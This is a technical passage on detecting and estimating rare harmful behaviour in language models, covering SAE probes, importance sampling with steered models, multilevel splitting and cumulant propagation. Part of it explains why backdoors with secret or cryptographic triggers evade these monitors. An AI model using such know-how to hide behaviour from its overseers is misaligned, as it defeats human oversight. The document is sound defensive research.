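Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity is unlikely to solve the problem. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their experiments, single latents became worse at detecting words starting with "a" as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The small dictionaries allowed 32 active latents per text, while the largest allowed 128. When the small ones were also allowed 128, the dip disappeared, which suggests that too few active latents had caused it.

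The two studies used different models and measures, so they do not settle whether absorption disappears at scale. Peng and colleagues show that the best latent for a broad feature improves on average, but monitoring also requires knowing which cases it still misses.

Allowing too many active latents causes false alarms instead. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, SAEs with few active latents tended to miss words that started with the target letter, while those with many also fired on words that didn't. None performed as well as a linear probe. Sparsity also determines how often the average latent fires, which is on about 1 in 1,000 inputs when 128 of 131,072 latents are active at a time. If a latent for the harmful feature in the running example fired that often, at most 10% of the inputs it flagged would be harmful.

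### Dictionaries that change between runs

Nelson and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features when only the random starting point changes. Chen and colleagues rate top-k SAEs as inconsistent between runs and L1 SAEs as consistent. The features also depend on the training data. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text, only 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with a median of just 1% for PCA.

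A developer might train several SAEs and trust only the latents that recur across them. This would remove many artefacts, but it would also tend to remove rare features, since common ones are more likely to recur. A latent that appears in only one of five dictionaries could be an artefact or a real feature that the other four missed, and a person would have to examine the inputs that activate it to find out.

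### Do SAE latents make better probes?

If a dictionary did contain v, a few harmful examples would be enough to pick it out. In the Gaussian model with 131,072 directions, one of which is v, the highest average score that four harmful examples reach by chance along any wrong direction is about 2.2. At a shift of 3.7, v would almost always have the highest average score, and the resulting probe would catch half the harmful inputs at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. An ordinary probe trained on four examples needs a shift of 11.2 to do the same.

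Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs give this kind of advantage. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with methods that used the original activations of Gemma 2 9B, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

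To avoid picking winners with hindsight, they chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They then compared the AUROCs on test data. With plentiful, balanced data, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average result. The harder conditions gave these results:

| Condition | Range tested | Average benefit of SAE probes |
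|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | None |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | None |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped | None; logistic regression did better |
| Changed inputs | 8 tasks with translated or altered text | None; SAE probes often did worse |

For the last two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data with wrong labels or from the original input distribution would be unreliable.

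A latent can fail when the inputs change. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. A developer could not have predicted this from the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms".

How well SAE probes perform also depends on what they are compared with. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the highest activation of each latent across all tokens, these probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all tokens, through learned attention weights. They note that another 2025 study, which found an advantage for SAE probes on safety data, compared them only with single-token probes.

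These results suggest that the dictionaries seldom contained a clean direction for the property being tested. The results do not show what would happen at a rate of 1 in 10,000, because the rarest class made up 5% of the examples and the test sets averaged about 1,900 examples each.

### Searching for what nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in an earlier paper, *Position* (2025), that such tests use SAEs for the wrong job. Detecting a given concept, steering a model towards it and removing knowledge of it all start from a concept that a person has specified. An ordinary probe can be trained specifically for that concept, and it has more information than an SAE, whose reconstruction loses part of the original activations. They expect SAEs to be more useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance.

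Two lines of work support using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to discover concepts. In one, researchers used SAEs to find concepts that predict which headlines attract readers and which party a speech in the US Congress comes from. In the other, researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of SAEs to find out what a language model represents while it adds numbers or plans the next line of a poem. Probes could have tested for these concepts only after researchers had thought of them.

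Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiments partly support this argument. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. When they had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with the dataset's label 25% of the time. Through another latent, they found that machine-written texts in a second dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human ones usually ended with a space. They later also found both problems with ordinary logistic regression, though they had first noticed them through the SAE.

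None of these discoveries involved anything nearly as rare as 1 in 10,000, but the Gaussian model shows how an SAE could help at that rate too. Suppose a developer counts how often each of 131,072 latents fires on a million trusted inputs and on the million new inputs of the running example. If one latent has direction v and fires at scores above 4, noise makes it fire about 32 times in each set. At a shift of 4, the 100 harmful inputs add about 50 firings in the new set. This excess is about six standard deviations, while the largest chance difference among all the latents is typically about 4.5. The developer would have found the harmful feature without labels at a shift of 4, whereas the fast methods that must find v from the data need a shift of about 15.

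However, the dictionary has to come from other data. Training an SAE is itself a fast method, so training one on the same million inputs would face the same computational limits on finding v. A larger dataset would help, and SAE training can use billions of tokens. With a billion inputs at the same rate, even PCA's threshold would fall from 25 to about 4.5.

Like an anomaly detector, the comparison also flags harmless changes in what users write about, because a new topic or file format makes the latents that represent it fire more often. But it gives the developer a list of latents, each with examples of the inputs that activate it, so the developer can dismiss a latent for a new file format once instead of dismissing thousands of inputs one at a time.

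## Can the probability of a behaviour too rare to sample be estimated?

Comparing how often latents fire can reveal an unnamed behaviour because the million new inputs contain 100 harmful ones. If the behaviour occurred on one input in a billion, those million inputs would almost certainly contain no cases, but a service answering two billion requests a day would produce about two cases daily. A developer who can recognise the behaviour when it happens may therefore want to estimate its rate ε from too few inputs to observe it.

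The simplest way to estimate the rate ε of a behaviour is to run the model on n random inputs and count how often the behaviour occurs. Finding one case takes about 1/ε inputs on average. The count averages nε with a standard deviation of about √(nε), so the estimated rate has a relative error of about 1/√(nε). Reducing that error to 10% takes 100/ε inputs, which is a million for a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 100 billion for a rate of 1 in a billion. A sample with no cases gives only an upper bound on the rate, about 3/n at 95% confidence.

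A developer can use fewer runs by sampling from a distribution in which the behaviour is common, approaching the behaviour in stages, or calculating its rate from a model of the activations.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, and then corrects for the substitution. Let p(x) be the ordinary probability of an outcome x and q(x) its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the average, over draws from the proposal, of

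h(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if x shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight. If the proposal makes an outcome 5,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000 of a case.

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply with probability 1 in 10,000, and a proposal raises this to 1 in 2 without changing the relative probabilities of the harmful replies. Every harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 100 draws about 50 are harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100, or 1 in 10,000. The relative error is 10%. Plain sampling would need a million draws to match it.

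The proposal must cover every important kind of case. Suppose half of the harm is of a second kind, which the proposal produces only once in a million draws. A sample of 100 will almost certainly miss it and give half the true rate. If a sample does include one such reply, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to 0.5, about 5,000 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over endless repetitions, but a developer who runs it once will probably get a figure that is too low, with nothing in the sample to reveal the error.

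### Steering a model towards harmful replies

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a model's replies to one fixed request. It estimates what fraction of the model's random replies to that request are harmful, rather than what fraction of inputs lead to harmful replies.

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it instead generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one reply that a judge model rated harmful. Some of these ratings may be mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless.

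To build a proposal, Angell and colleagues steer the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations while it writes:

1. Compute the difference of means between unsafe and safe examples, as for a difference-of-means probe. This is the steering vector.
2. Add a multiple of the steering vector to the activations, which makes harmful replies more common, and draw replies from the steered model.
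3. Compute each reply's probability under the original model and under the proposal.
4. Weight each harmful reply by the ratio of the two, and average over all the replies.

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between the two models at each token compound. If the logarithm of the ratio between their token probabilities varied by 0.1 per token, independently, the weights of 1,000-token replies would typically vary by a factor of about 24 in either direction. Angell and colleagues reduce this variation by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, because later tokens then don't change the weight. They can also mix the two models' token probabilities. They chose the steering strength, switching point and mixture using a tenth of the requests, and used the same settings for every request.

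With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies overall. The comparison is weak for the rarest harm, because a plain sample of 10,000 often contains no cases when the rate is 1 in 10,000, and they left out the requests for which this happened. Some of their estimates are also far too low to check. For one request to Phi-4, another small model, the estimate is 5 in a trillion, and seeing one case at that rate would take about 200 billion replies. A proposal that missed the most common kind of harmful reply could produce an equally low estimate.

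The rate also depends heavily on the wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times. One request to Llama-3.1-8B, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated rate of 1.3 in 10 million, while one rewording of it had a rate of 28%. If only 1 user in 1,000 chose the rewording, it would produce about 2,000 times as many harmful responses as the original. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in real use.

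The formula 1 − F(t)ⁿ predicts the worst case among n new requests by giving the probability that at least one has a rate above t, where F(t) is the fraction of requests with a rate of t or less. With F estimated from 30% of the rewordings, the formula predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. The random split seems to have put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which would make this test easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

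### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs a score that shows how close an input has come to causing the behaviour. It turns one very small probability into a product of larger ones:

1. Draw N inputs from the ordinary distribution and score them.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of them, such as a tenth, exceeds, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are N inputs again.
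4. Change each copy at random, using moves that preserve the ordinary distribution among inputs above the threshold. Reject any move that takes the score below it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the level at which the behaviour occurs, then multiply the surviving shares.

Suppose the score is Gaussian and the behaviour occurs when it exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of 1 in a million. If a tenth of the inputs pass each threshold, the six thresholds are about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, and multiplying the six pass rates gives 0.1⁶. With 1,000 inputs per stage, each stage has a relative error of about 9.5%, and the combined error is about 23% if the stages are independent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million inputs for the same accuracy. Splitting uses 6,000 inputs, but they account for only part of the computation, because each copied input needs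 many moves before it is practically independent of the original.

The method is called adaptive when it sets the thresholds from the scores during the run. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use subset simulation, a version of the method that needs only a model's replies. Step 4 is hard to apply to text, which has no small random moves, so they generate each prompt from a short list of Gaussian numbers. A fixed formula turns the list into a sequence of points in a second model's embedding space, where every token has a position. The token nearest each point goes into the prompt. Small changes to the numbers then change a few tokens at a time.

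Eshra and colleagues estimated how often such prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies, which waste computing power. Reply length is a good score because a model must pass through every shorter length to reach an extreme one. They tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report estimates from as few as 200 replies. A sample of 200 is enough only for moderately rare behaviour. For example, two stages of 100 replies, each keeping a tenth, can estimate a probability of 1 in 100 with a relative error of at least 42%.

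The estimates varied considerably depending on which model generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues caution that the estimates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not measure how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids the difficulty with text by applying random moves to activation vectors. It uses a benchmark that Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published in 2024, when they defined the problem for language models and named it low-probability estimation. The benchmark has three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and activation vectors of width 512. The inputs are strings of independent random tokens, drawn from one of eight distributions. The rare event occurs when the model gives a particular token the highest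 probability of coming next. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution to obtain reference rates. Parulekar and Liu tested tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

Their score is the target token's output score minus the highest score of any other token, so the event occurs when the score is above 0. They compute it from the last layer's activation vector, without running the rest of the model again. They need a formula for the ordinary distribution of activations to choose moves that preserve it. They record 65,536 activation vectors, rescale them to equal variance in every direction, and model each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The moves combine random noise with a pull towards typical activations. With 2,000 vectors and 40% kept at each stage, reaching a rate of 1 in a billion takes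 about 23 stages.

The estimates were roughly centred on the reference rates, but those for individual tokens could be far off. Across ten combinations of model and input distribution, the typical error ranged from a factor of about 5 to more than 1,000, partly because Parulekar and Liu included some tokens that the method had badly underestimated before. Repeating the calculation for the same token usually changed the estimate by no more than about 25%, so averaging several runs would not remove these errors. The reference rates also have errors, but much smaller ones. At a rate of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain about four cases, which gives a relative error of 48%.

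The assumed tail caused many of the worst errors. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 tokens with the two-layer model on the hardest input distribution. With Gaussian tails, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With their standard Student-t tails, one estimate was that low, and with still heavier tails, none were. Without reference rates, a developer would find it hard to choose a tail. The moves can also produce activation vectors that no text would cause.

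### Extrapolating from a model of the activations

If a formula describes the activations, it may be possible to calculate the tail probability directly. The simplest method is to measure a score's mean and standard deviation on a few thousand inputs and assume that the score is Gaussian. The probability of a score more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean is then 1 in a million, but small departures from the Gaussian shape can change this figure substantially. A skewness of only 0.1 would raise it to about 2.8 in a million, according to the standard first correction for skewness.

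Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition uses more of the data. It splits each recorded activation vector into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 real vectors give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes the two parts are independent. Rescaling the activations makes the two parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other.

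Parulekar and Liu compared this method with their own and with two of Wu and Hilton's importance samplers, which search for text that triggers the event:

| Method | Time per token, two-layer model | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over text | 72 or 132 seconds | Finds no cases and returns zero |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.3 seconds | Too high, especially for the rarest events |
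| Splitting in activation space | 408 seconds | Far too low for some tokens |

When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the decomposition did best. Underestimates are the worse error for a developer deciding whether a dangerous behaviour is rare enough to ignore, so the decomposition may be preferable. It is also faster, taking a second compared with seven minutes for splitting.

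### Cumulant propagation

ARC, the group behind mechanistic anomaly detection, has developed a method that runs no inputs through the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how the network's weights transform the distribution of its inputs. They study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between multiplying a vector by a table of weights W and applying a fixed function to each entry. In their main experiments this function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

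The method describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above measure departures from a Gaussian distribution and are all zero for a Gaussian. The version that stops at the second order works as follows:

1. Start with the input distribution, in which every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 and all covariances are 0.
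2. At each layer, multiply the list of means by W, and replace the covariance matrix Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Treat each neuron's value as Gaussian, and calculate its mean and variance after ReLU.
4. For each pair of neurons, multiply their covariance by the average slope of ReLU at the first neuron and by the average slope at the second. For ReLU, this slope is the probability that the neuron's value is positive.
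5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer, then multiply by the final table of weights. The means that result are the estimate.

In the first layer, with the random weights that Wu and colleagues use, a typical neuron has mean 0 and variance 2 before ReLU, and mean 0.56 and variance 0.68 after it. In a layer of width 4,096, the covariance between two neurons typically has a magnitude of about 0.03 before ReLU. Step 4 multiplies this by each neuron's slope of 1/2, which reduces it to about 0.008. This step is an approximation, but its error is small because the covariances are small. The variances are too large for the same approximation, so step 3 calculates them separately. When Wu and colleagues removed such refinements, the error no longer shrank as the network became wider.

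More accurate versions also track cumulants of order three or four, using the same Hermite polynomials that appear in low-degree tests. If the highest order tracked is K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/dᴷ as the width d grows. The method works because each neuron's value is a sum of many randomly weighted inputs, so it is nearly Gaussian.

The method can need much less computation than sampling. To reach a mean squared error of δ², plain sampling needs about 1/δ² runs of about d² operations each, or d²/δ² in total. Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version needs only about d/δ² operations, a factor of d fewer. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials, and requires δ² to be at most of order 1/d². These operation counts leave out constants that depend on the depth. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions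 had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with the same amount of computation when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

To test their method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the function's average is a probability. They used networks with four hidden layers and tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For probabilities around 2 in a million, the relative error was under 30%. Plain sampling would need about six million runs to match that, roughly 1,100 times as many. The method was more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method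 was much better than always estimating zero. The closest alternative measured the first three cumulants by sampling and then extrapolated in the same way, so most of the benefit came from including the third cumulant.

These results depend on random weights and Gaussian inputs. A trained language model has neither, and training may produce coordinated weights that make neurons far from Gaussian. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights. They hope to separate trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this for later work. Applying the method to language models is also difficult because nobody has a formula for the distribution of users' prompts.

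### The matching sampling principle

ARC's wider goal is to show that, for any estimate obtained by sampling, some method that calculates from the network's weights is at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. The method may also use information about how the weights came about, such as a record of training. Neyman and colleagues at ARC proposed this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, in 2025. Wu and colleagues give the intuition that deliberately choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

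Their theorems prove the principle only for wide random networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. It remains open for very deep random networks, and for networks of fixed width when the required error becomes very small. The problem is harder still for trained networks and for networks designed to mislead.

Even if the principle is true, it guarantees little by itself about very rare behaviour, because it only requires matching the accuracy of sampling, which is a low standard there. If a behaviour has probability ε, the typical error of an estimate from n samples is √(ε/n), while the error of answering zero is ε. Answering zero is therefore more accurate whenever ε is below 1/n. The rare-event experiments are encouraging because the method did much better than the principle requires.

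### Why an isolated trigger is so hard

Each approach replaces the missing cases with an assumption about the event:

| Approach | What it needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A proposal that produces every important kind of case | The estimate is usually too low |
| Multilevel splitting | A score that rises on the way to the event | The stages give no advantage over plain sampling |
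| Cumulant propagation | A formula for the inputs and weights that behave as if random | The error has no known limit |

A backdoor that activates only when 20 random bits in the input match a secret pattern would activate on about one in a million inputs. If the model behaves identically with 0 and 19 matches, splitting fails because every harmless input has the same score, leaving no basis for choosing which inputs to keep. Splitting would work well if the score counted matching bits, because inputs with 15 matches could lead to inputs with 16. Importance sampling also fails, because it needs a proposal distribution that produces the secret pattern more often, and nobody can build one without knowing something about the pattern. A steered model can give a correct estimate that harm is very unlikely for a given request without the trigger, but this gives no information about the same request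 with the trigger.

Splitting in activation space may still return an estimate, because the score can rise smoothly between activation vectors even when it does not between inputs. But that estimate comes from the assumed tails of the activations and is unrelated to how often the trigger occurs. A sample of 65,536 inputs has a 94% chance of not containing the 20-bit trigger. A 40-bit trigger would be a million times rarer, yet the recorded activations and the estimate would be almost the same.

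Reading the weights can do better if the trigger is simple. Suppose a neuron adds 1 for each bit that matches a 20-bit trigger, subtracts 1 for each mismatch, and fires if the total exceeds 19. The total has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 4.47, so a Gaussian calculation gives a firing rate of about 11 in a million. This is 11 times too high, but it shows, before anyone has seen the trigger, that the neuron can fire. Later layers are harder because a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the neuron's on-off output would practically never get near 1. A calculation that kept only those two numbers would lose the signal at the next threshold. A trigger hidden with cryptography could defeat any efficient method of reading the weights. The matching sampling principle allows for this by giving the estimator access to the process that chose the weights, but a developer who suspects tampering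 would rarely have that information.

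## How do trained networks differ from the random models behind the limits?

Cumulant propagation works well on networks with random weights but has no guarantee on trained ones. The detection limits have a similar weakness, because they come from the model x = z + bμv, which makes four assumptions about activations:

- The activation vectors are independent of one another.
- The background z is Gaussian.
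- The background has the same variance in every direction.
- The signal direction v has no special relation to the background.

Trained language models can violate all four. Some violations raise the shift μ that a detector needs, and others lower it.

### Tokens from one text are not independent

The running example takes one token from each input, so its million activation vectors come from a million different texts. Developers often record every token instead, which gives them many more vectors from the same amount of computation. But the tokens of one text share a topic, a language and a style, and the network represents much of this shared information at every position.

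In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how long such information lasts. They rescaled each layer's activation vectors to have mean 0 and an average squared length of 1, then computed the average dot product between vectors τ tokens apart. This autocorrelation, c(τ), is 0 for independent vectors and 1 for identical ones. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Much of the autocorrelation came from sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents that stay active over long stretches of text, since removing them lowered it significantly.

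Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, tried to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of earlier ones. In two language models, the vectors from the previous 500 tokens captured up to 80% of the variance. If the vectors were independent noise in 4,096 dimensions, 500 of them would capture about 12%. The 80% figure overstates how predictable the activations are, because the method fits the weights using the vector being rebuilt. A few directions with very high variance may also account for much of the 80%.

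Suppose 100 tokens of one text are so similar that they count as one sample. A million vectors then contain only 10,000 independent ones, and the variance that a hidden direction must add before PCA can detect it, √(d/n), rises tenfold:

| | One token from each of 1,000,000 texts | 100 tokens from each of 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Added variance needed | 0.064 | 0.64 |
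| Largest noise eigenvalue | 1.132 | 2.69 |
| Shift needed at a rate of 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 80 |
| Harmful texts expected | 100 | 1 |

A developer who ignored the dependence would expect no noise eigenvalue above 1.132, but about 1,500 of the 4,096 would exceed it. The difference in the last row affects every method, because a sample of 10,000 texts may well contain no harmful text.

Real tokens are less similar than this. When a developer averages n tokens, the effective sample size is roughly

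n / (1 + 2(c(1) + c(2) + c(3) + …)).

If the background is close to Gaussian, the effective sample size for estimating variances, and therefore for PCA, depends on the squares of the autocorrelations instead of the autocorrelations. If the autocorrelation c(τ) were 0.9^τ, a million tokens would give an effective sample size of about 53,000 for estimating an average and 105,000 for estimating a variance. A persistent feature stays correlated over more tokens than the average direction does, so its effective sample size is smaller.

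Dependence between tokens can also make a signal easier to detect. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a latent's direction continues after the tokens that activate the latent, and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. If a harmful feature lasts for 100 tokens while the background along v changes independently at each token, averaging the scores over those tokens makes the shift 10 times larger relative to the noise.

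If the background changes slowly and the harmful feature appears suddenly, the developer can instead subtract the shared noise, as Hall and Jin do. Lubana and colleagues' method, Temporal Feature Analysis, similarly splits each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. In the best case, removing 80% of the variance along v would increase a shift of 2.5 to 5.6. If both the feature and the background last for the whole text, extra tokens barely help.

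The background also changes as a text goes on. Lubana and colleagues found that activations occupied more dimensions at later positions. A detector fitted to short texts may therefore flag long ones just for being long.

### Some directions vary far more than others

In many trained language models, a few fixed coordinates of the activation vector take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, especially at the first token of a text. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, that coordinate contributes about 70% of the vector's average squared length. A detector that flags long vectors would then mostly respond to this coordinate, which would also be the first principal component.

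The Marchenko-Pastur law describes noise with equal variance in every direction, so a large eigenvalue in a real network may reflect only background variance that differs between directions. Suppose the variances fall in inverse proportion to their rank and average 1 over the 4,096 directions. The largest is then about 460 and the smallest 0.11, and about 400 directions exceed the noise limit of 1.132 even though the data contain no rare behaviour.

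*Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) notes that such power-law spectra appear in data ranging from neural populations to proteins. It proposes a null model whose only structure is a power-law hierarchy of variances. A developer using this model would look for eigenvalues that depart from the power law, which is a more sensible test if the activations have a power-law spectrum.

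EigenTrack, a hallucination detector by Ettori and colleagues, uses the Marchenko-Pastur law as a null model for activations. One input to its classifier is how far the eigenvalues for a short window of recent tokens depart from the law. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.894 on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and finds that hallucinated answers stay closer to the law than factual ones. These results show that the spectrum is useful to a classifier with labelled examples. But an eigenvalue outside the law's range isn't necessarily a signal, because correlation between neighbouring tokens also pushes eigenvalues out of that range.

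Ettori also uses the law to compress networks, keeping only the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the noise limit and then retraining. This removed 81% of the parameters of BERT-base, and accuracy rose by 1.8% on average over three language tasks. Most directions were evidently unnecessary for those tasks, but the same procedure could delete a rare feature. In the running example, a shift of 5 raises the variance along v only from 1 to 1.0025, which is well within the noise.

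### The signal direction may be quiet or noisy

Uneven variance helps a developer who can measure it. Let δ be the difference between the average harmful and the average harmless activation vector, in the network's original units, and let S be the covariance matrix of the background. The best linear readout then has a shift of

μ = √(δᵀS⁻¹δ).

Suppose the harmful behaviour moves the activation by 0.5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.5 along another with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reading the activation along δ, the combined shift, gives a shift of 1.0 standard deviations. Weighting each direction by the inverse of its variance raises this to 5.0, with nearly all of it coming from the second direction.

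How easily a harmful feature can be detected therefore depends on how it relates to the background. A feature that overlaps with common topics and styles lies in noisy directions, so it has to be stronger in absolute terms to be detectable, while even a tiny feature can be detectable if it lies in directions where ordinary inputs cause little variation. PCA on the original activations would probably miss such a tiny feature, because it ranks directions by total variance.

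### Heavy tails break the false-alarm rate

Two earlier results suggest that activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Parulekar and Liu's estimates of rare events were mostly far too low when they assumed Gaussian tails. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe for agents' false reports also missed many more of those reports than we would expect from its AUROC.

The next table shows what happens if a developer sets thresholds from a Gaussian, but the harmless scores follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same mean and standard deviation. (The choice of 5 is only an example.)

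| Intended false-alarm rate | Threshold | Actual false-alarm rate | False alarms among 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.5% | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.52% | about 5,200 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.24% | about 2,400 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 0.14% | about 1,400 |

At an intended false-alarm rate of 1%, the error is small enough to overlook. At 0.01%, the developer gets 2,400 false alarms instead of the expected 100, and with a shift of 5, precision falls from 47% to under 4%. To restore the intended rate, the developer has to raise the threshold to 7.5. Catching 90% of the harmful inputs then requires a shift of about 8.6 instead of 5.0.

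Heavy tails also produce false hits in searches for high kurtosis. At a shift of 5, the harmful inputs in the running example add about 0.06 to the excess kurtosis along v, whereas a coordinate with these Student-t tails has an excess kurtosis of 6. The search would find the heavy-tailed coordinate long before v. Moderate tails affect PCA less, but extreme vectors can produce false hits there too. Among a million inputs, one vector with a length of 1,000, about 16 times the typical length, adds 1 to the variance along its own direction, which is enough to create an eigenvalue of about 2.

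### Training can amplify a signal

So far, v has been a random direction, but training can make some directions easier to read. When a later layer uses a feature, its readout suffers from the same background noise as a probe's. Strengthening the feature reduces the layer's errors, so training tends to strengthen it.

This gives a rough lower limit on the shift for behaviour that a model performs reliably. Suppose a model sabotages code on 90% of trigger inputs and on fewer than 1 in 10,000 others, and that this choice depends on one weighted sum of Gaussian activations. The shift at that layer must then be at least about 5. A linear probe with the right direction could do as well as the model at the same layer. The argument fails if the model combines features nonlinearly, as a cryptographic backdoor does. Training also has fewer examples from which to strengthen a rare feature.

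*Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2024) compared trained networks with random ones. The networks had to learn from labelled examples to tell pure Gaussian inputs from inputs that differed along one hidden direction. Both kinds had two layers and five hidden neurons per input dimension. Both layers learned in the trained networks, while the random-feature networks kept random weights in the first layer and learned only the second.

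In one task, the second class had six times the normal variance along the hidden direction. In the other, the researchers rescaled the inputs so that both classes had the same covariance matrix, which left only higher-order differences such as kurtosis. The number of training examples needed grew with the width d as follows:

| Difference between the classes | Trained networks | Random features |
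|---|---|---|
| Variance along one direction | Proportional to d | Proportional to d², with worse accuracy |
| Higher-order structure only | Proportional to d² | Still at chance with examples proportional to d² |

In the trained networks, some first-layer neurons turned towards the hidden direction, which the random first layer could not do. Székely and colleagues explain that the answer in the second task requires a fourth-order polynomial, but random features can represent only a quadratic approximation of it.

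Training did not beat the low-degree limits. For the second task, these limits predict that fast methods need about d² examples, although a search with unlimited computing time needs only about d. The developer's advantage is that the network may already have learned the direction from a training set far larger than a million inputs. However, these experiments used synthetic data in which every example of the second class carried the signal, so they don't show how well training amplifies a feature that occurs in 1 in 10,000 inputs.

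Higher-order structure also matters in real data. Székely and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which removing this structure from the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, lowered the accuracy of several deep networks by up to 65 percentage points. A Gaussian null model has no such structure, so a test for any departure from the Gaussian would mostly detect harmless features that the network uses all the time.

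### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

If training creates the features that matter, an SAE should find much more in a trained network than in a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained top-k SAEs on five versions of each model:

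- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with every weight replaced by Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word looked different each time.

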